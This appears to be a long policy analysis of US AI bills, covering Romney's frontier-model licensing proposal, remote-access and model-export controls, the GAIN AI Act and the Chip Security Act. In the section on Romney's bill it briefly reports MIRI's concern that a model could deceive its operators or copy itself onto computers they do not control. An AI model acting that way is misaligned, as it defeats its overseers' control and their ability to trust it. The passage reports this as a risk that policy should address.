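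In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Hassan's office, the sponsors called the test a "take-home test" and promised a "presumption of approval." The second phrase isn't in the bill, but the bill worked that way because a model was legal to release unless the office acted. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024), developers would have had to give the office its 90-day window. But the bill did not expressly require them to wait, and it prohibited only the release of a model that the office had already rejected. Commerce could probably have closed this gap with its power to set timelines.

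The change also reduced the government's flexibility somewhat. With tiered licences, it could have allowed a company to offer a model to vetted customers but not to publish it for download. S. 5616 gave the office no explicit power to approve a release with conditions.

### Misuse but not loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies dangers from highly capable AI, called the framework "an excellent first step" in comments to Romney's office, but objected that it dealt only with people misusing AI (MIRI 2024). A model might cause a catastrophe even when its users mean well, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself to a computer they don't control. Because this could happen during training or internal use, MIRI wanted tests throughout development as well as before release. It also asked for mandatory outside audits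 so that companies would not be "grading their own homework".

MIRI also objected to the compute threshold. It cited research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in April 2024 would need a sixteenth as many, about 6 × 10^24, by December 2026. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold quickly.

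The senators had partly anticipated the complaint about scope. In their letter, they described the framework as adding to proposals on other risks, not replacing them. Their bill then tightened the limit by barring the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, though it provided for a study of new risks every two years. The Commerce Secretary could only recommend that Congress change the threshold, and the bill did not require outside audits.

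The bill still addressed a small part of MIRI's concerns. A test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack is useful whether a criminal or the model itself starts the attack, but it would not show whether the model is inclined to deceive its operators. The bill had no test for misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, therefore overstated the bill's scope by calling it a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*).

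### Objections to prior approval

IBM still opposed licensing. Its vice president Chris Padilla wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm, and argued that outside experts find dangers faster when companies publish their models, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Publication does help experts find flaws, but MIRI pointed out that anyone can cheaply remove a published model's safety training, and the company can't take the model back once an expert has found the flaw.

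The sponsors made more concessions to this side. Moran said they wrote the bill after feedback from the technology industry, and the developer-run test, the deadline and the presumption of approval all made it easier to release a model. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that the bill provided security "at little or no cost to innovation". That seems too generous, since a 90-day delay matters to a company whose competitors release new models every few months. Reason (2025) reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation later called S. 2938 "a federally mandated veto point", but S. 2938 has no veto, so the description fits S. 5616 better.

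Similar arguments returned in 2026, when the White House considered requiring approval before release. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that the cost of approval favours large companies over startups. Romney and his colleagues had written that new rules must not "bar new entrants", but S. 5616 included this only as a statement of principle and did not exempt small firms.

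An article on the website of Encode, an AI policy group, includes other criticisms. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said that government approval would create "a false sense of security", because a laboratory can't reproduce all the ways people will use a general-purpose model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute raised a First Amendment concern, since the amendment normally bars the government from requiring people to get permission before they speak. He thought that some safety rules could probably avoid this problem. A review confined to weapons seems more likely to avoid it than most rules.

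In the same article, Helen Toner of CSET made what may be the strongest argument against a veto. She said that many of the worst risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would lengthen the time when outsiders can't examine them. She preferred to give government experts early access without a veto. MIRI was also worried about internal use, though it wanted more regulation. S. 5616 would have satisfied neither, because its review began only when a company was ready to release a model.

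### After Romney

In June 2024, Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses". The month before, Schumer's working group had published its AI road map, which mentioned existential risk once and left legislation to the ordinary committees.

The Senate referred S. 5616 to the Commerce Committee, which took no recorded action before the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists only the bill's introduction, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, marks it as defunct. Romney had not run for re-election, and John Curtis took his seat. The other four sponsors stayed in the Senate, but none appears to have reintroduced the bill. Moran was well placed to do so as a majority-party member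 of the Commerce Committee, which lists its 2025 members in *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). Support for licensing had faded by then, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that had come to worry more about overregulation.

Romney's bill set a maximum fine of $1 million a day, and the later S. 2938 makes that amount the minimum. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations, as Romney's bill did, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*.

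In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress argues that this turned a supposedly voluntary review of new models into "de facto licensing". In August a group of senators wrote to the administration to complain about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked for a clear public framework and named misalignment as one of the risks to address (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). S. 5616 would not have prevented the administration from using export controls this way, but it would have entitled a company to an explanation, a second review and an appeal if the new office blocked its release.

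## The Remote Access Security Act and the ENFORCE Act

In spring 2024, while Romney's group was proposing a licence for releasing models in the United States, members of the House introduced two bills to widen the export law. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control who uses an advanced chip over the internet as well as who buys one. The ENFORCE Act would have given BIS clearer power over exports of AI models. Both bills won their recorded votes by wide margins, but neither is law. In November 2026 the administration did much of what the first bill proposed without Congress, through a BIS rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

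### Renting a chip instead of buying it

Suppose a Chinese AI company wants 5,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. BIS would normally refuse a licence to ship them to China, or to the company's own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian firm could buy the same chips, keep ownership of them, and rent them to the Chinese company. The Chinese engineers would send their code and data to Malaysia over the internet and get a trained model back.

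This was legal because of how BIS read the word "export". In January 2009 the agency advised that selling computing capacity through a cloud service falls outside its rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS likewise didn't count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the user couldn't download the program or receive its code.

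That reading fits a law about shipments, since the chip stays where it is, but an AI developer needs only the chip's computation. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House in January 2026, "You can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

### How the bill would amend the export law

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, in the version that the House passed, amends ten sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In most of them it simply adds "remote access" to the existing list of exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. The new definition has five parts:

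- The item falls under US export jurisdiction.
- A foreign person gets access to it through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The access is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent.
- The Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The bill would add remote access to the activities that the president "shall control", and let the Commerce Department require licences for it and punish violations. Criminal penalties would still require the same proof of intent.

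Because of the last part of the definition, the bill bans nothing by itself. The Malaysian firm could keep renting out its chips until the Secretary found a serious risk and BIS wrote a rule. The department would have to tell the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee what risk a planned rule addresses, how it would work and how it might affect the US economy, but it wouldn't need their approval.

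The power is broad. The text the House voted on refers only to "a foreign person", although Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the definition applied to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The power also covers goods, software and technology, not just chips, according to *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS could therefore, in principle, restrict a foreign customer's use of an American AI model through a website. The item can be inside the United States, so the definition would also cover a Shanghai company that rents chips in Virginia.

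### Two House votes and the Senate Banking Committee

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the first version of the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152, on 29 April 2024. The House passed it, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* lists no further action. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

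Lawler tried again on 7 April 2025 with U.S. Congress' *H.R. 2683* (2025), joined by three Republicans and two Democrats. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51–0, within two days of its introduction by the dates in Congress Docket's *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act*. The bill did not reach the House floor for another nine months.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22 on 12 January 2026, with 39 members not voting. Lawler brought it up under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and nobody spoke against it during debate. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026) shows that all 202 Democrats who voted were in favor and that all 22 opponents were Republicans. About twice as many Republicans voted against each of two trade bills that the House passed the same day.

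The two parties supported the bill for different reasons. Gabe Amo, the Rhode Island Democrat who managed the debate for his party, attacked President Trump for dropping a Biden-era chip rule without replacing it, and said the bill "demands that the administration act". Huizenga liked that it gave "all administrations" authority and flexibility. The text is closer to Huizenga's description, since it lets the Secretary decide whether to act. Members can agree on granting a power more easily than on a particular use of it, so the 369 votes for the bill are weak evidence of how many members would vote to cut off a specific customer or country.

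The Senate received the bill and sent it to the Banking Committee the next day. A matching Senate bill, S. 3519, already existed. On 25 June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the two bills (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and Congress Docket's page from that month lists the January referral as the latest action. Even a large House majority could not make a Senate chair schedule a vote. According to later reports, the package for the 2027 defense bill included remote-access language, but that bill was not yet law in early December.

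### The ENFORCE Act and exports of AI models

The ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) is short for the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on 8 May 2024 with one other Republican and two Democrats (AGORA, *ENFORCE Act*, 2024). He argued that BIS could stop chips from reaching China but "lacks the clear legal authority to control the export of AI systems", according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. An American company barred from selling a Chinese customer the chips to train a model might still be able to sell it the finished model.

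Under the bill, BIS could have required a licence to export a "covered AI system". Until BIS wrote its own definition, the term would mainly have meant any system that shows, "or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security (quoted in Baker Botts' *Bipartisan Coalition of House Lawmakers Introduces Legislation*). Unlike Romney's compute threshold, this interim definition depended on what a model could do, so it would have covered small but dangerous models. It could also have covered many ordinary ones, because a developer can retrain a good coding assistant to write malware. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) answered that the bill only expanded the agency's authority, so BIS could design controls that didn't needlessly harm American innovation.

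The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–3 on 22 May, two weeks after its introduction, according to its *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* lists no later action, and the bill expired at the end of that Congress without a House floor vote.

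### Objections from industry and defenders of open models

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, wrote to McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat on 16 May (*Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act*, 2024). It argued that export licences for models would make American companies less competitive and help foreign ones, and that AI changes too quickly for traditional licensing. According to a SIIA summary of its position, it preferred reviews through the US AI Safety Institute and the process set up by President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

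Defenders of openly released models raised other concerns in a letter dated the day before the committee vote, which the ACLU (2024) published. They pointed out that much of modern AI rests on work that anyone could use, including the programming tools PyTorch and TensorFlow. Open models are also cheaper for scientists and easier to adapt, and other researchers can reproduce the results. The defenders also raised the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley*, a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court had held that the amendment protects source code as speech. It is less clear whether it also protects a model's weights, and the letter acknowledged a debate about this.

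Supporters thought the first worry was unfounded. *The Remote Access Security Act and ENFORCE Act*, a coalition letter on the Foundation for American Innovation's website, said that its signers also supported open-source AI and that BIS already exempts open-source technology. BIS acted consistently with that exemption in January 2025, when it put controls on the weights of some advanced models but not on published weights. Still, the exemption was in the agency's regulations, where a later administration could narrow it, so writing it into the bill would have been safer.

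The exemption also weakens the case for the bill. A Chinese laboratory can download any weights a company publishes, so the licence requirement restricts only companies that keep their weights private. In Axios' *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024), Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center said that controls on closed models would hurt companies like OpenAI and help open-source developers like Meta, and that officials would find it too hard to track where software goes.

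The January 2025 controls also showed that BIS was willing to regulate model exports under existing law. The administration did so again in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. The ENFORCE Act would mainly have made such actions harder to challenge in court.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS took the same approach to rented chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

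The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which takes 758 H200s or 223 B300s. A Chinese company could still rent 757 H200s, but even at top speed the chips would take more than two years to perform 10^26 operations.

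An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites, because BIS adds them together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers later changes of use. If the Malaysian firm buys its chips for local customers and later signs up a large Chinese one, it needs a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

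Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier files reports.

The rule doesn't go as far as Huizenga's slogan. BIS will review applications from data centres with Chinese customers case by case, but will apply a presumption of denial to Chinese companies that want to own the most advanced chips abroad. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee and cosponsored Lawler's bill, called the rule "an important step".

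### What the rule leaves for Congress

BIS still has no explicit power over remote access, so it applied the new requirement to the export or transfer of the chips. The requirement therefore differs from Lawler's bill in several ways.

| | Remote Access Security Act | BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status | advanced | in force |
| What can need a licence | remote access itself | exporting or transferring chips for certain data centres |
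| Items | goods, software and technology | advanced chips and related items |
| Customers | any foreign person | companies tied to China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country |
| Minimum amount | none | more than 12 million TPP |
| Chips that stay in the United States | covered | apparently not covered |

The last row probably shows the largest gap. A chip installed in a Texas data centre is never exported, so a Chinese company that rents it seems to fall outside the rule, no matter how many chips it uses.

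The rule is also on weaker legal ground where chips are already abroad. Wiley's lawyers think it narrows, but doesn't entirely overturn, the old position that cloud computing isn't an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about existing data centres "contestable". As recently as May 2026, guidance from BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop their ongoing activities. An operator whose chips haven't moved since 2025 could reasonably question whether it has exported anything. Under Lawler's bill that wouldn't matter, because BIS could regulate remote access directly.

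The bill would do much less to make the policy last. It lets the Secretary decide which remote access is a serious risk, so BIS could still withdraw the November rule. Congress would have to write the licence requirement into the statute to keep the restriction in place under a less willing administration.

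## The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would put a condition on BIS's existing power to license chip exports, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a new power. A company would have to offer its advanced AI chips to American buyers and certify that it had no backlog of American orders before it could get a licence to sell them to China. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, got the measure into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2026, which passed in October 2025. The White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

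### What a seller would have to certify

GAIN AI stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Banks and Warren submitted one version of the act as an amendment to the defense bill in early September 2025 (Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025)). On 6 November they introduced a revised version as a separate bill, S. 3150, with two more Democrats and two more Republicans (U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025)). Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi had introduced a very similar House bill, H.R. 5885, six days earlier.

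Under S. 3150, a company that applies for a licence to sell covered chips to a buyer from a "country of concern" must certify four things:

- It offered the chips in a public notice, gave American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for them, and gave preference to those who did.
- It has no backlog of American orders for the same chip or a comparable one made with similar production lines or supplies.
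- It can't reasonably foresee that the sale will cause a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for American customers, within 12 months.
- It isn't giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS would have to reject any application without the certification. It would review applications with the certification under its ordinary licensing policy and could still reject them. The bill therefore wouldn't require BIS to approve any sale to China, and it wouldn't itself ban sales of chips that no American buyer wants.

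The two Senate versions differ a good deal in scope.

| | September amendment | S. 3150 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | TPP of 2,400 with a performance density of 1.6; TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2; or high bandwidth | the same, plus any chip with a TPP of 4,800 and chips already on the BIS list |
| Chips not meant for data centres | no exemption | exempt |
| Sales that need a licence | to every country outside three groups of allies and partners | to companies located or headquartered in a country of concern, or with a parent there |
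| Sales that need a certification | to countries under a US arms embargo, or that host or plan to host their military or intelligence sites | the same sales that need a licence |
| "Backlog" | not defined | a documented order that is late or will be |
| Public notice | includes price and quantity | need not reveal prices, customers, contract terms or delivery dates |
| American-owned data centres abroad | no exemption | exempt from some licences if the owner is "trusted" |

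The bandwidth test matters most for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay below the BIS limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is too low for the other test. But the bill also covers any chip with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the H20's is about 4,000. BIS approved H20 sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The certification would have applied to those sales.

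S. 3150 also bases the certification requirement on where the buyer is headquartered, whereas the amendment based it on where the chips would go. If a Chinese company wanted chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, the seller would have to certify under S. 3150. Under the amendment, the seller would have needed a licence, but would have had to certify only if US intelligence judged Malaysia a country of concern. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) puts the number of countries of concern at about two dozen.

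The exemption for trusted companies would loosen existing controls. An American cloud company could send chips to its own data centres in most of the world without certain licences, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, it would need security measures against diversion and annual audits or attestations. It couldn't put more than half its total computing power, measured in TPP, outside the United States. Entities based in countries of concern couldn't own more than 10% of the company.

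BIS could add new technical tests to the definition of a covered chip only after three years, or after two under the House bill. Neither bill expressly lets the agency remove an old test, so the definition could become too broad as ordinary chips improve.

### An order for China and a customer in Texas

Suppose a startup in Texas orders 1,000 H200s in April, with a signed purchase order giving the quantity, price and delivery date. Delivery normally takes six months, but the chips still haven't arrived in December, when a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 of the same chips.

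Under S. 3150 the startup's order is a backlog. The seller can't make the certification, so BIS would have to refuse a licence for all 10,000 chips, even though the startup is waiting for only 1,000. If the startup had ordered in September instead, its order would not count as a backlog as long as the seller could deliver by March.

The seller delivers the 1,000 chips and publishes a notice for the 10,000. The startup has about three weeks to respond, and asks for another 2,000. It then has 15 business days to take "material steps" to complete the purchase. BIS would have to define these steps, but paying a deposit would be an obvious one. If the startup takes them, it gets its 2,000 chips and up to 8,000 remain for the Chinese company. If the startup loses interest, BIS's rules would set out when the seller could go ahead with the original sale.

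The seller must still certify that it can't foresee a backlog in the next year. It would struggle to do so if it had told its investors to expect a shortage of H200s in the spring. BIS could refuse the licence even if the seller made the certification.

The outcome was less clear under the September amendment, because a "backlog of requests" could have included an order placed the day before. Whenever demand exceeded supply, some American customer would probably have been waiting, so the rule would have worked as a ban. Banks seemed to want roughly that, saying on a podcast that companies couldn't export to China if there was "a backlog or demand" for the chips at home, as quoted in Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

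### Were American buyers short of chips?

In the amendment's opening findings, Banks and Warren wrote that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest ones. They also wrote that production for China and similar markets was using up factory capacity. They gave no figures in the findings and named no buyer who was waiting. After the Senate vote, Warren said the measure would keep small businesses and startups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

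The claim about factory capacity is plausible. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as a modified H100, one of Nvidia's main chips for American customers at the time, and says the H20 uses a type of high-speed memory also found in other AI chips. Making more of one chip may leave less memory and factory time for the other. But this depends on whether suppliers were already at capacity, which the findings don't establish.

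Nvidia denied that there was a problem. A spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill that would force it* (2025) that the company's worldwide sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything" and expand the market for many American businesses. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* calls the shortage a problem "that does not exist" and quotes a similar assurance from Nvidia. These assurances are weak evidence because Nvidia sells the chips, although it is also best placed to know how late its orders are.

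Brookings cites better evidence, from two of Nvidia's largest customers. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that for several years her company had been short of space or power, not chips "per se". These remarks are evidence against a general shortage, but they are weak evidence about universities or startups, which can't order on Microsoft's scale and may well wait longer.

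Both companies nevertheless supported the bill, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Transport Topics. The bill would have protected their access to chips ahead of Chinese competitors, which is useful even to a company that isn't yet short of them. The later exemption for trusted companies would also have made it easier for them to equip data centres abroad.

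If Nvidia was right that no American customer was waiting, the certification should have been easy to make. Critics of the requirement argued that the process would be costly even without a shortage, because a Chinese buyer who knew that an American could take the chips after weeks of negotiation might offer less or buy from someone else. Brookings also expected the public notices to push prices down. S. 3150 partly addresses this by letting sellers keep prices and contract terms private, but the Chinese buyer would still risk losing the deal.

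The bill's wording is a more serious weakness. Regulators and sellers could disagree about what counts as a "commercially standard" delivery time, and a shortage that was hard to predict can look obvious a year later. Nvidia also depends on other companies' factories, so it could face a backlog it didn't cause. The bill limits the forecast to what a seller could "reasonably foresee" from material information it had, which should protect a careful company. The company would still have to defend its forecast to an agency that could penalise it for misrepresentation.

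Nvidia might also have struggled to comply with both a US law that put American customers first and the conditions China places on chip mergers. When China's competition regulator approved one of Nvidia's acquisitions in 2020, it required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips, the Congressional Research Service reports. Chinese merger conditions can also require a chip company to treat Chinese and other customers alike.

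CSIS objects that the measure is protectionist industrial policy and has little to do with national security. That criticism is mostly fair of the certification, which depends on whether other buyers want the chips, not on what the Chinese buyer will do with them. But Banks and Warren did have a security aim. Their September amendment also included a "sense of Congress" that Commerce should deny export licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Such a statement has no legal force, and S. 3150 omits it.

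### Into the Senate's defense bill

Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed an amendment on 4 September that included the requirement to serve American buyers first, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The amendment was a substitute for the whole text of the defense bill. Because it contained the chip measure, Banks and Warren no longer needed to win a vote on their own amendment.

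The House passed its defense bill on 10 September by 231–196. Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) notes that the bill contained neither the GAIN AI Act nor the Remote Access Security Act.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was already urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure that month. The administration worried that the measure would undermine a strategy of selling American chips worldwide and conflict with recent deals over sales to China, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Sacks also argued publicly that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips, and that the United States risked losing the AI race to China and its chipmaker Huawei if it didn't ease export controls.

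Wicker kept the provision in his substitute, which the Senate adopted by unanimous consent on 9 October before passing the defense bill 77–20. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists no separate vote on the GAIN AI Act, so the 77 votes don't show how many senators supported it. Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips* confirms that the Senate-passed version kept the right of first refusal and the backlog test.

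### Why negotiators left it out

The White House stepped up its campaign in November, while the armed services committees were negotiating the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 November, citing four sources, that officials had called key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to keep the chip restrictions out. Sacks had led the effort, and the White House Office of Legislative Affairs now backed him. A day later, Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) also reported that officials were urging members to reject the measure, and noted that the sponsors had designed their "America first" framing to appeal to the administration.

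Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Washington on 3 December. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that he argued against the GAIN AI Act in a meeting with President Trump and also met members of Congress. Outside Speaker Mike Johnson's office, he told reporters only that he was there to "answer questions about AI". That week, a person familiar with the defense bill told Bloomberg that it did not include the act.

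The reporting leaves little doubt that the White House and Nvidia both asked Congress to drop the provision, but what persuaded the negotiators is much less clear. Transport Topics and Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) relied on unnamed sources for news of the omission, and neither quotes a congressional leader giving a reason. The leaders also didn't all agree, since the Senate's top Democrat, Chuck Schumer, had cosponsored S. 3150.

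White House opposition is the most likely reason negotiators dropped the chip provision but kept a version of the limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Both had been only in the Senate bill, so the chip provision's absence from the House bill made it easier to drop but can't fully explain the decision. Trump supported overriding state AI laws, but negotiators left that proposal out too, so they didn't simply follow his wishes.

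According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026), the House approved the negotiated text 312–112 on 10 December, and the Senate approved it 77–20 on 17 December. The Senate vote was the same in October, when the bill still included the GAIN AI Act. Trump signed the negotiated text on 18 December.

### The H200 decision

MeriTalk reported that the final text came out on the night of Sunday 7 December, although the Congressional Research Service dates its release to the following day. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Bloomberg had reported the omission of the GAIN AI Act days before, so the announcement can't have caused the omission.

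The two decisions may still have been connected. Transport Topics reported at the time that the White House was already considering H200 sales while it lobbied against the measure. Officials who wanted more exports had reason to support the sales and oppose the measure. But Sacks had been fighting the measure since September, when the chip at issue was the much weaker H20, and none of the reporting shows that negotiators removed the measure to clear the way for the H200.

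The GAIN AI Act would have required Nvidia to offer each batch of H200s to American customers first and barred it from selling any to China while it had an American backlog. Trump could still have changed the licensing policy, but he could not have waived those conditions with an announcement.

BIS adopted a weaker form of the same idea in its January 2026 rule, whose conditions on H200 sales also protect American customers' orders. According to Pillsbury, the rule applies equally to AMD's competing MI325X. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes giving priority to American data centres as one purpose of that month's chip measures. The administration had accepted some of the reasoning behind a law it had spent months opposing, one that put American buyers first. But the rule gives American customers no public notice and no right to take over a sale.

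The GAIN AI Act counts as advanced because the Senate passed it as part of a defense bill. PolicySoup's *S. 3150 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the separate bill as still in the Senate Banking Committee. On 4 December 2025, before the final defense text was public, three cosponsors of S. 3150 joined other senators in introducing a stricter bill, the U.S. Congress' *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025* (2025). It would prohibit licences to export advanced chips to foreign adversaries, whether or not an American customer was waiting.

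## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some way of checking, after the sale, that exported AI chips haven't ended up in China or another barred destination. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later with three other Republicans and four Democrats. A House committee approved the House version unanimously in March 2026. The act is one of the three measures cleared for the 2027 defense bill, but it isn't law.

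### How many chips smugglers divert

A typical diversion begins with a legal sale. A company in Malaysia, say, buys chips that it is allowed to have, then resells them to a buyer in China. BIS can see the first sale but has "no reliable way" to know where the chips end up, Tao Burga of IFP says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Criminal cases and press investigations show that this happens on a commercial scale. In March 2026 a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer was under indictment for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites another case from that month, in which the Justice Department said two Americans and a Chinese national had plotted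 to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, closer to the price of an eight-chip server than of a single chip, so the 600 may be servers. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

US investigators hid tracking devices in some AI chip shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Faisal reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

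The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The cases above add up to a small fraction of that, which could mean that investigators catch few smugglers or that the estimate is too high. CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* calls the diversion indisputable but says its exact volume is unknown.

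The case for action doesn't depend much on the exact number of chips. If 450,000 chips as fast as the H200 worked together at top speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 31 hours, and a tenth as many would take 13 days. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, and some are slower, but even a low estimate leaves enough for a serious training run.

### From tracking every chip to a choice of methods

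The House *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it, covers the advanced chips on the BIS control list and computers that contain them. It would require location verification for exports to any foreign country, whether Germany or Malaysia.

The requirement has become looser since then. The table compares the introduced bill with the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved. Rehman (2026) quotes and criticises the approved text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

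| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the check must show | the chip's location | whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | site audits or inventories, company certifications, location signals, or another method Commerce chooses |
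| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | one year after enactment |
| Who decides | Commerce | Commerce, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments |

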